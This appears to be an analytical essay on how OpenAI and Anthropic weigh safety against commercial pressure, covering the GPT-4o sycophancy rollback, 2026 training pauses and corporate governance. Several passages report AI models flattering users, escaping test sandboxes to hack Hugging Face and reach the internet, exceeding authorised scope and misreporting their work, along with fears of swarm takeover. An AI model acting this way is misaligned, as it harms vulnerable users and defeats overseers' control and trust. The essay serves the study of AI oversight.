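OpenAI and three of its employees disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The three employees told the Times that the tone team had opened an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. If it did, OpenAI's leaders overruled a specific warning, which is worse than discounting vague unease.

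OpenAI already listed sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid, but its launch process had no test for it. The work required doesn't explain the gap. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and a test like that would have taken far less than the three months of extra work in our earlier example. OpenAI's blocking safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and in this case the harm came from giving well-meaning users what they seemed to want.

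The withdrawal involved a more deliberate trade-off between reducing flattery and keeping other improvements. OpenAI went back to a March version known as GG, which Altman publicly counted among the versions that were too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further.

Flattery seriously harmed some people. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, since some of the people may already have been ill. Not all of the cases happened during the few days when HH was in use.

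### When users prefer the less safe product

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that some colleagues objected when OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023, because they didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important metric. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the metric as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful, which is a reasonable but limited defense.

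OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not be the cause, since lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more. Even so, a company that measures success by heavy use will count use by some of its most troubled users as success.

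GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, flattered people less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford who tested it with Common Sense Media, a group that rates media for families, found it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo included a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

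Business customers pay extra for reliability. But Turley's message suggests that the extra revenue from safety (R) may be negative for a consumer chatbot, at least in the first months, because some people come back less often when the chatbot stops praising them. The Times did not report that anyone loosened a safeguard to reach the 5% goal. But that month OpenAI let users choose a friendlier personality and announced erotic conversations for adults, after Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems.

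On 1 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over Google's Gemini 3, three years after Google had done the same over ChatGPT. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that he wanted OpenAI to pause side projects such as its Sora video generator for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. He also delayed advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to the Associated Press (2025).

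Part of the pressure on OpenAI was financial. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and had to keep increasing its subscription revenue to satisfy investors. Axios (2025) added that OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure. But the projects these reports describe as delayed were all commercial, and one of them, advertising, would have brought in revenue. The reports give no sign that OpenAI skipped a safety test during the code red, whereas Google overruled a risk evaluation in its hurry over Bard.

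OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 despite user protests, which had saved the model once before. The company said 0.1% of its users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at 100,000 people. In a hypothetical worst case where all of them had paid $20 a month and then left, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year, about 0.24% of the nearly $10 billion it had predicted from ChatGPT for 2025. By then, retiring the model put little revenue at risk, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would give up for safety.

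### Pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their closed environment during a test of hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reported. Several more pauses followed at both labs.

The details below come from company announcements and three news reports: Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* for August, the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* for September, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* for November.

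| Made public in 2026 | Lab | What it held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | Possibly critical hacking ability in its Astra model, and signs of misalignment |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside evaluations of hacking ability; riskier training environments, for several weeks | Followed unauthorised access by its own models during tests |
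| About 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent reached the internet from a training run and queried an outside chatbot |
| Late September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The main training run for its next model, from November to January | No incident, according to the company |

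OpenAI's framework helps explain the August pause. Its highest risk level is "critical", and under the 2024 version, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if the risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking. Altman also said the company had always promised to act if capabilities advanced faster than safety work. Other AI incidents had drawn attention to safety that summer, so a funder who wanted OpenAI to ignore its own rule would have had to argue for it at an awkward time.

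Employees had some influence too. Andrew Freedman, head of the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause even more researchers would have left. OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people who had worked on safety. Replacing such people is expensive, so investors may gain from a pause that persuades others to stay.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the agent had reached the internet, and said it would resume other work only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It had released a new model on 22 September, days before announcing the pause. A lab can therefore keep earning money from existing products while it stops work on their successors.

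GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to being a product. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on telling users what kind of work it had done. Those are safety problems that paying customers would also dislike. A company that uses an agent to tidy one database doesn't want it to alter three others and misreport what it did. As with Meta's delay of Muse, the commercial and safety reasons for waiting overlapped.

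OpenAI has not said what any of this cost. The company loses few sales at first during a training pause, because customers keep using its existing models. It can also use some of the idle machines for safety research or to serve customers. It loses more if its next model arrives late and customers have already switched to a rival.

Suppose a new model would raise a lab's annual sales of $50 billion by 10%, but its release is delayed by three months (these figures are invented). The delay costs $1.25 billion in sales. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in late 2025. For shareholders who could lose all of that in a catastrophe, the delay would make up for the lost sales if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by a quarter of a percentage point. So a lab can hold back a model without acting against its investors' interests, provided that it believes the risk is real and the delay reduces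 it.

None of the reports on these pauses names an investor who objected. Private investors rarely complain in public, so their silence is weak evidence that they consented. Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing safety. That made its early investors wait longer to sell their shares on an exchange, which may have cost them more than a short training pause.

### Anthropic's call for a slower pace

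On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and he feared that a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a swarm might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

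Amodei argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic's CEO proposed three steps: outside evaluators in each lab with the same kind of access as employees, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and co-ordination with other governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

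Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay, and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. According to Wang and Soni, who reviewed the company's prospectus for Reuters, new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, and the company told investors that a lab has to keep bringing out overlapping releases to stay at the frontier. The company was speaking about releases in general, not specifically defending the release of Opus 5.5.

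The release didn't break a promise. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and his essay committed Anthropic only to admitting evaluators. But he had also written that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and a reader could reasonably have expected that to affect the next flagship model. The essay named commercial incentives as a cause of racing, and Anthropic then told investors in its prospectus that its revenue depended on frequent releases.

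On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own models would not need one as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. On 31 August it announced that it had halted some evaluations and training environments. This was much narrower than stopping a model's training, so it didn't contradict the earlier statement, but the safeguards evidently needed more work than that statement had suggested.

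Anthropic's best claim to have sacrificed a competitive advantage for safety is its handling of Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit old security flaws in widely used software. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, cites an October post on X in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic had announced in April that the model was unreleased, which supports part of his account, but the size of the lost lead is his own estimate.

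Holding Mythos back may have slowed Anthropic's sales growth, but growth was still fast. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was higher than in the entire first half. Anthropic may have had so many customers waiting for computing power that one more model would have added little revenue, or it may have lost a lot of sales that don't show up in its accounts. Any lost sales were easier to bear because the company was doing well than they would have been if it were short of money.

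### The November delay and its critics

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if security and alignment work wasn't good enough by January.

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next AI model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Small-scale research continued during the delay. Over several months, the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from teams that train and run models, and it was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It had also recently paused the general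 release of new frontier models.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. The blog Tech Trenches objected that outsiders cannot check the company's delay to pretraining, because they never saw the original November date and will not see the day pretraining starts. It also pointed out that Anthropic had shipped two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, ten days before its shares began trading, and argued that the delay had not held up anything the company could sell that quarter.

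Some evidence suggests that the delay was real. In its S-1 of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month". It listed this among the risks and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Investors could therefore read about the delay before buying shares at the IPO. Because a false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

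Outside evaluators could eventually settle such questions. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, even though the company has called for a slower pace. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice.

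Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period, which starts when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During this period, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but it may still use it for safety and security research if it judges this safe. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called a 14-day wait for each model generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that AI might reach a dangerous level after six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would add at most 84 days, and probably less, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. On the same assumption, Amodei's proposed law would add 360 to 540 days.

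The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 makes commercial sense. Anthropic would give its rivals an advantage in every generation if it alone waited 90 days, but no lab would lose its place if the law made them all wait. Gan's model of the race, in which a single cautious lab achieves much less than a common rule, supports asking for the law. Critics can reply that a company sincerely worried about losing control of its models within a year ought to accept a disadvantage of more than two weeks.

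### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once contained a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By Amodei's account, the company was then in the first month of holding Mythos back, so it was still exercising some of the restraint that the pledge was meant to secure.

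In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI should first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly disclose the adjustment.

A clause that lets a lab loosen its safeguards once a rival sells an equally dangerous model without comparable ones is reasonable to the extent that the lab's caution would then prevent less harm. But the lab itself judges whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, and it does so when it has the most to gain from launching. If every lab adopted such a clause, the least careful developer could lower everyone's standards.

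Under Anthropic's current policy, a lab with a comfortable lead can more easily wait, while one that is level with its rivals or behind them may not pause at all. Labs' relative positions change quickly, so investors and the public can't know in advance when the policy would lead to a pause.

Both companies have since held back training when their weakened rules may not have required it. Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic delayed a training run, and OpenAI paused training in August while it was rewriting its framework. This is better than pausing only when the rules require it, but it also means that executives can resume whenever they judge that they have done enough, with no fixed standard for anyone to hold them to. Axios noted in August that the length of such pauses would depend partly on market pressure.

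### What 6% of research computing means

Anthropic has disclosed little about its safety spending, which makes it hard to judge its priorities by spending rather than promises. In its prospectus, it called safety work "resource-intensive" and said the returns were unclear. It also told investors that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. Reuters found no figure for safety spending in the prospectus. The only available figure, from a separate statement in September 2026, is that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work.

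This share leaves out the computing that serves customers. If, hypothetically, research used half of all Anthropic's computing power, safety would have had 3% of the total. The share also leaves out staff time. Someone who reads a model's conversations for signs of deception needs a salary but few chips, so the percentage could understate the company's safety effort.

Deciding what counts as safety work is also difficult. Training a model to follow instructions accurately makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a definition of safety broad enough to include that work would raise the percentage. A single week in July can't show a trend, especially since Anthropic moved many employees to safety work in the following months. The share could fall even while safety work grew, if other research grew faster.

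Investors could not judge how much safety they were getting from an annual figure for safety spending, even an accurate one. OpenAI's users would probably have benefited more from a cheap sycophancy test, run before April 2025 and able to block a launch, than from a much larger budget for research whose findings nobody had to act on.

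## Can a company's legal structure protect safety decisions from investors?

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected investors to press for profit and tried to guard against that pressure through their companies' legal structures. Both companies are now public benefit corporations (PBCs). Each also has a separate body that chooses directors and is supposed to put the mission first. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

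Directors' decision to delay a launch will hold only if investors can't vote them out or win a lawsuit against them. The directors also need employees and suppliers to cooperate, which no charter can guarantee.

### What a PBC's directors must do

The board of an ordinary American corporation tries to maximise the value of the company's shares. Under Delaware law, the board of a public benefit corporation must balance that aim with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and the public benefit stated in its charter. A company can rewrite that statement. Anthropic's charter now refers to humanity's long-term benefit, but Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version aimed at "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

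The word "balance" gives directors a lot of discretion. In the earlier launch example, waiting three months cost shareholders $2 billion and spared society an expected $5 billion of harm. A PBC's directors may wait, because the law requires them to consider people outside the company, but they may also launch if they honestly believe the model's benefits to users will outweigh that harm. Judges would rarely interfere with either choice, because under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess decisions that directors make with care and without conflicts of interest.

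Few people can sue over how the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) balance profit against other interests. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that PBC laws let shareholders sue but give no such right to the other people whose interests directors must consider. A bereaved family can still sue over a relative's death, but not over the directors' failure to give safety enough weight. Shareholders could bring that claim, though they are more likely to complain about lost profit.

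Some scholars consider PBC status nearly redundant because the business judgment rule also protects directors of ordinary corporations. Meta, for example, is an ordinary corporation and held back its Muse agent for months. PBC status may help most in boardroom arguments. Many directors believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, but at a PBC a colleague who wants to launch can't end the discussion by citing that duty.

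### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI started as a charity funded by donations. It had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose. Normally only a director or a state attorney general can sue to enforce such duties.

When OpenAI, a nonprofit, needed more money, it created for-profit subsidiaries and sold shares in them to investors. Employees moved to these companies and also received shares, while the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organisation. Investors, including Microsoft, agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI also promised that investors would not benefit from licences for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

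A cap that high hardly affects an investor's incentives in an ordinary launch. Suppose an investor put in $1 billion, her return is capped at $100 billion, and an early launch would raise the value of her stake from $5 billion to $6 billion. She would keep the whole gain, so she has the usual reason to want the launch. The cap matters when a gamble could pay far more than $100 billion. If rushing recklessly had a 10% chance of making her stake worth $1,000 billion, that chance would be worth $100 billion to her on average without the cap but only about $10 billion with it.

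The board's control was a more general safeguard, because it let directors with no duty to shareholders overrule or dismiss management.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. One director later said the aim was to "strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". Although no shareholder could vote the directors out, they reinstated Altman a few days after the firing, and most of those who had fired him left the board.

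Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). The threat was credible because Microsoft was willing to hire them and already supplied OpenAI's computing power, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it had the rights to continue the work. If the employees had left, the directors would have kept legal control of OpenAI, but the company would have had almost no staff.

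The employees' shares gave them a financial reason to want Altman back. An engineer with $2 million of OpenAI shares (an invented figure) stood to lose most of it if the company collapsed, whatever she thought of the board's reasons. *Amoral Drift* treats this interest as central. But employees may also have trusted Altman more than they trusted the directors, or thought that dismissing him endangered the mission. We can't tell from their threat to resign which motive mattered most.

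Microsoft's influence came from its job offers, even though it had no votes on the board. The offers made it possible for employees to act as a group because they could all leave for the same employer. A venture fund with the same number of shares could have complained to the directors, but it couldn't have hired all the employees.

Some sworn evidence about the crisis came out in a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, an early donor who now owns a rival lab. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI had betrayed the nonprofit mission by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them, which suggests that they had lost trust in him as well as worrying about the technology. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk, but it did not decide whether the board was right to fire Altman.

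Microsoft and the employees wanted the chief executive back, but none of this shows that they wanted less safety testing. Still, the directors who had been most concerned about safety lost their seats, and OpenAI replaced them mostly with prominent people from government and the technology industry. Later boards will have those directors' removal in mind when they consider overruling management.

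### OpenAI after its restructuring

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Its nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint every director, so Microsoft can't appoint one even though it owned about 24% of the company by autumn 2026. Microsoft's remaining influence comes mostly from its share of OpenAI's revenue and from selling it cloud services.

The duties changed as well. *Amoral Drift* quotes an agreement that required one of the old subsidiaries to "give priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits". Exempt purposes are the charitable aims that justify a nonprofit's tax exemption. A PBC's directors only have to balance the mission with profit, so on paper the new rule is weaker.

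Conditions set by state attorneys general make up for some of this. They require the Foundation to focus on safety and security, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. Attorneys general are useful enforcers because, unlike shareholders, they don't lose money when a launch is late. But they also have many other responsibilities and may know little about a launch until it has happened.

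The veto is strong, but the people who hold it are not very separate from the people they check. Gioino reports that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told her that Altman selected the current board. Research summarised in *Amoral Drift* found that companies controlled by foundations, which are more common in Europe, resist commercial pressure better if the foundation's directors and the company's managers are somewhat separate.

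During the restructuring, OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Fried doesn't think this matters much, because the attorneys general's conditions remain. He is more worried that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax those conditions if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. Whether the conditions held would then depend on whether the officials refused.

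### Anthropic's trust and share classes

Anthropic set up its trust in 2023. The trust at first elected one of five directors, then a larger portion of the board as time passed and the company raised more money. For its IPO, Anthropic added a special share for the founders, so it now has five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Ordinary shareholder votes | Special power | Economic stake |
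|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% | Its percentage can't be diluted | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None on most matters | Elects and removes most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Votes on a few specified matters | No |
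| N | Mainly Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | None | Yes |

The founders are even more secure than the 50.1% suggests, because they also own Class A shares. *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering* (Financial Express) puts each founder's personal holdings after the IPO at 1.6% of the total vote, or about 11% for all seven. If they agree, they control roughly 61% of ordinary votes. Special shares for founders are common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one share class, according to figures cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's version is unusual because no single founder controls the special share.

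A majority of the founders decides how to vote the share. If they can't reach a majority, the share's vote follows the Class A split, which would give public shareholders real influence. With seven founders, a yes-or-no question always produces a majority unless someone abstains, but if one left, the other six could split evenly. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

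Anthropic's ordinary shareholders would gradually gain power at that point. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some of them in any year. The trust would still choose the majority of directors.

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who held the seven board seats in early October 2026, before the listing. The trust controlled four of them. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, filled three. The fourth had been vacant since May. Dario and Daniela Amodei sat for the ordinary shareholders and Yasmin Razavi for the investors who held preferred shares. Since the IPO, the founders' votes decide elections for the seats outside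 the trust's control.

The trust has less power over decisions than its control of the board implies. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus gives the trust no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It would have to elect directors willing to do so.

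The trustees can request whatever information they reasonably need, though the company can withhold some things, such as confidential customer information. The company must also give them advance notice of certain actions, including a transfer of a sufficiently capable model. An earlier charter gave them five days to intervene before a sale of shares carrying at least half the votes, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Five days is very little time to find and elect new directors, so the notice helps only if the trust's existing directors are ready to object.

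Much therefore depends on the trustees' views. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth seat was empty. thezvi judges the trust to be a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". These trustees might restrain a reckless chief executive, but they would probably rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a particular model was dangerous.

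The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments, so the people they oversee have a say in who is appointed. *Amoral Drift* expresses doubt that trustees with such short terms will come to feel like owners, a feeling that research on foundation-controlled companies has linked to success. But a short term also makes it easy to replace a trustee who has stopped paying attention.

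Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, the stock exchange Nasdaq counts the company as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement to have a fully independent committee for nominating directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, but its safety and risk committee consists of outsiders, Narasimhan and Liddell.

### Who can overrule the trust

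When Anthropic created the trust, it let a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. The majority required would grow over time. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had helped draft these rules as the company's outside lawyers, explained them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* and called the shareholders' power "a kind of failsafe" that protected them.

Critics saw it as a serious weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another LessWrong post, argued that the trust's purpose was to act against the interests of people with a lot of money at stake. If those people can abolish the trust, it may yield to them before they use that power.

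Anthropic's charter, taken alone, makes the trust look much safer from shareholders. In the September 2026 version, loops found no provision that let shareholders override the trust. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary share required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. From this, loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

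The prospectus that followed seems to give much of this power to the founders and employees. thezvi, who read it closely, concluded that together they can overrule the trust. The employees would presumably vote through their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they pledge to charity. thezvi also noted that one of the trust's board seats is "trickier" than the rest, so the trust may not have a straightforward majority of four votes out of seven.

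It is unclear whether outside investors kept their earlier power after the listing. If they did, their ability to use it would depend on which shares Anthropic counted. If the founders' Class F share counts, outsiders have at most 39% of the votes and cannot use the power without the founders. If only Class A shares count, the founders hold about 22% and everyone else 78%, which could be enough for a large majority. But public shareholders rarely vote as one block, and Amazon and Google hold shares without ordinary votes.

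If thezvi's reading is right, the company's own people are a greater threat to the trust's power than outside investors are. Anyone who trusts the founders' judgement on safety more than investors' would prefer this. But it also means that Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are among the people the trust is supposed to oversee, belong to the group that could help overrule it.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies gradually give up their social commitments. They argue that it can happen even if every shareholder cares about the harm a company does, as long as each one owns very little of the company.

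Shareholders who care about safety may still sell to a bidder who plans to cut it. In a hypothetical company, a million shareholders each own one share worth $100. A bidder offers $110 a share and plans to make the money back by cutting safety work, which will do $50 million of harm to outsiders. Each shareholder minds a dollar of harm to others as much as losing ten cents herself, so the harm feels like a $5 million loss. If the decision were hers alone, she would refuse the offer. But if she has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, the harm counts for only $5 in her decision, less than her $10 gain, so she sells. The other shareholders reason the same way, and the takeover succeeds.

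Managers who expect a bidder to take over the company and cut its safety work may cut it themselves first to keep their jobs. Hart and Zingales suggest that founders can prevent this with special voting shares or a board that shareholders can't replace.

Anthropic has both. It states in its prospectus that the structure could hinder an unwanted merger, a takeover offer or an attempt to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. A bidder could buy every share on the market and still lose a vote to the founders. This prevents the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales worried about, at least while the founders stay.

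*Amoral Drift* argues that AI labs have defended themselves against the wrong people. A lab depends on scarce researchers and on the few big companies that supply its computing power, and both get shares in the lab, either as part of their payment or by buying them. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any investor does, and no special share class can prevent them from stopping the lab's work by leaving. The chapter predicts that both OpenAI and Anthropic will drift towards maximising profit.

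The November 2023 crisis fits this argument very well, but employees don't always push a company to put profit first. When OpenAI paused training in August 2026, one observer thought more researchers would have left if it hadn't. Researchers who are hard to replace have the same bargaining power whether they want a higher share price or more caution, so their effect on safety decisions depends on what they believe and how much of their wealth is in the company.

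Anthropic's founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares, and Class E gives more votes to employees who pledge more to charity. Both should weaken the link between personal wealth and votes, but they don't remove it. At the IPO price, the 20% each founder would keep was worth about $4 billion. People who have pledged shares to a cause they care about may also want those shares to be worth as much as possible.

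Since the chapter appeared, Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause, as the theory would predict, but it has also held back Mythos and delayed a training run.

### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

In a paper that Gioino describes, Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, make nearly the opposite complaint. They argue that the guardians of a company's mission can have too much legal power and end up harming both the investors and the mission.

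One example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Seven American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months.

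In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors of Ben & Jerry's and gave an Israeli company the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later separated from its ice cream business.

Fried thinks OpenAI repeated the pattern. The directors who fired Altman believed he couldn't be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI, but he is still there, and they and several leading safety researchers have left. Gioino adds that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI to start their own companies, didn't set up a similar oversight body at either one.

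Fried prefers Anthropic's design because shareholders could end the trust. He argues that guardians who know investors can remove them will push for their mission but stop short of a disaster. He made this argument in June 2026, before the listing. If founders and employees now hold the power to overrule the trust, the trustees have a reason to avoid angering them and much less reason to worry about investors.

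The comparison has three problems. Gioino counts only three companies that have ever given such guardians power over investors, which is too few to establish a pattern. Unilever's shares could have fallen for other reasons during those months. And a board that delays a dangerous model may protect the shareholders' own investment, unlike one that gives up some ice cream sales for a political principle.

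Employees and Microsoft forced OpenAI's directors to reinstate Altman within days, so the directors were unconstrained, as Fried describes them, only in the legal sense. Giving investors more power wouldn't have helped the directors keep Altman out. More support among the staff might have helped, or a partner that couldn't take over OpenAI's work.

Making directors harder to remove can also protect careless ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta resisted shareholders who raised child safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares protected him from investors who wanted more caution and from those who wanted more profit.

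### A vote to delay a profitable model

In a hypothetical case, each company has a finished model that would earn $2 billion over the next three months. Most of its directors want to spend those months on more safety testing, but the chief executive wants to launch.

At Anthropic, the empty board seat could decide a $2 billion question about whether to launch a model. Suppose the trust's directors want to wait and the others want to launch. If only three of the trust's four seats are filled, the vote is three to three. Under the September 2026 charter, the chief executive breaks ties as long as he is a director without a conflict of interest, so the model launches. If the fourth seat is filled by someone who agrees with the trust's other three directors, the board votes four to three to wait.

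Even a four-to-three majority, or 57% of the directors, might not always have been enough. Earlier versions of the charter required approval for certain matters from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred shareholders. loops found that the September charter no longer contained this rule. Nobody outside the company knows whether the rule would have covered a launch, because the agreement listing those matters was not published.

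OpenAI's directors could vote to wait. The Foundation could replace them, but it would probably agree with them because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board.

| Who might try to undo the delay | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shareholders | Can't appoint directors | Can't outvote the founders or remove the trust's directors |
| Strategic investors | Microsoft can press through its commercial ties or offer jobs to staff | Amazon and Google lack ordinary votes but supply computing power and resell Claude |
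| The body that appoints directors | The Foundation can replace any of them | The trust can replace the four it elects |
| Founders | No comparable special share | Could overrule the trust if employees joined them, by thezvi's reading |
| Employees | Can threaten to leave | Can threaten to leave or side with the founders |

A shareholder could sue the directors at either company but would probably lose. The directors would say they were balancing profit against the interests of people the model might hurt, and a court would accept this if they had considered the matter carefully and had no personal stake in the result.

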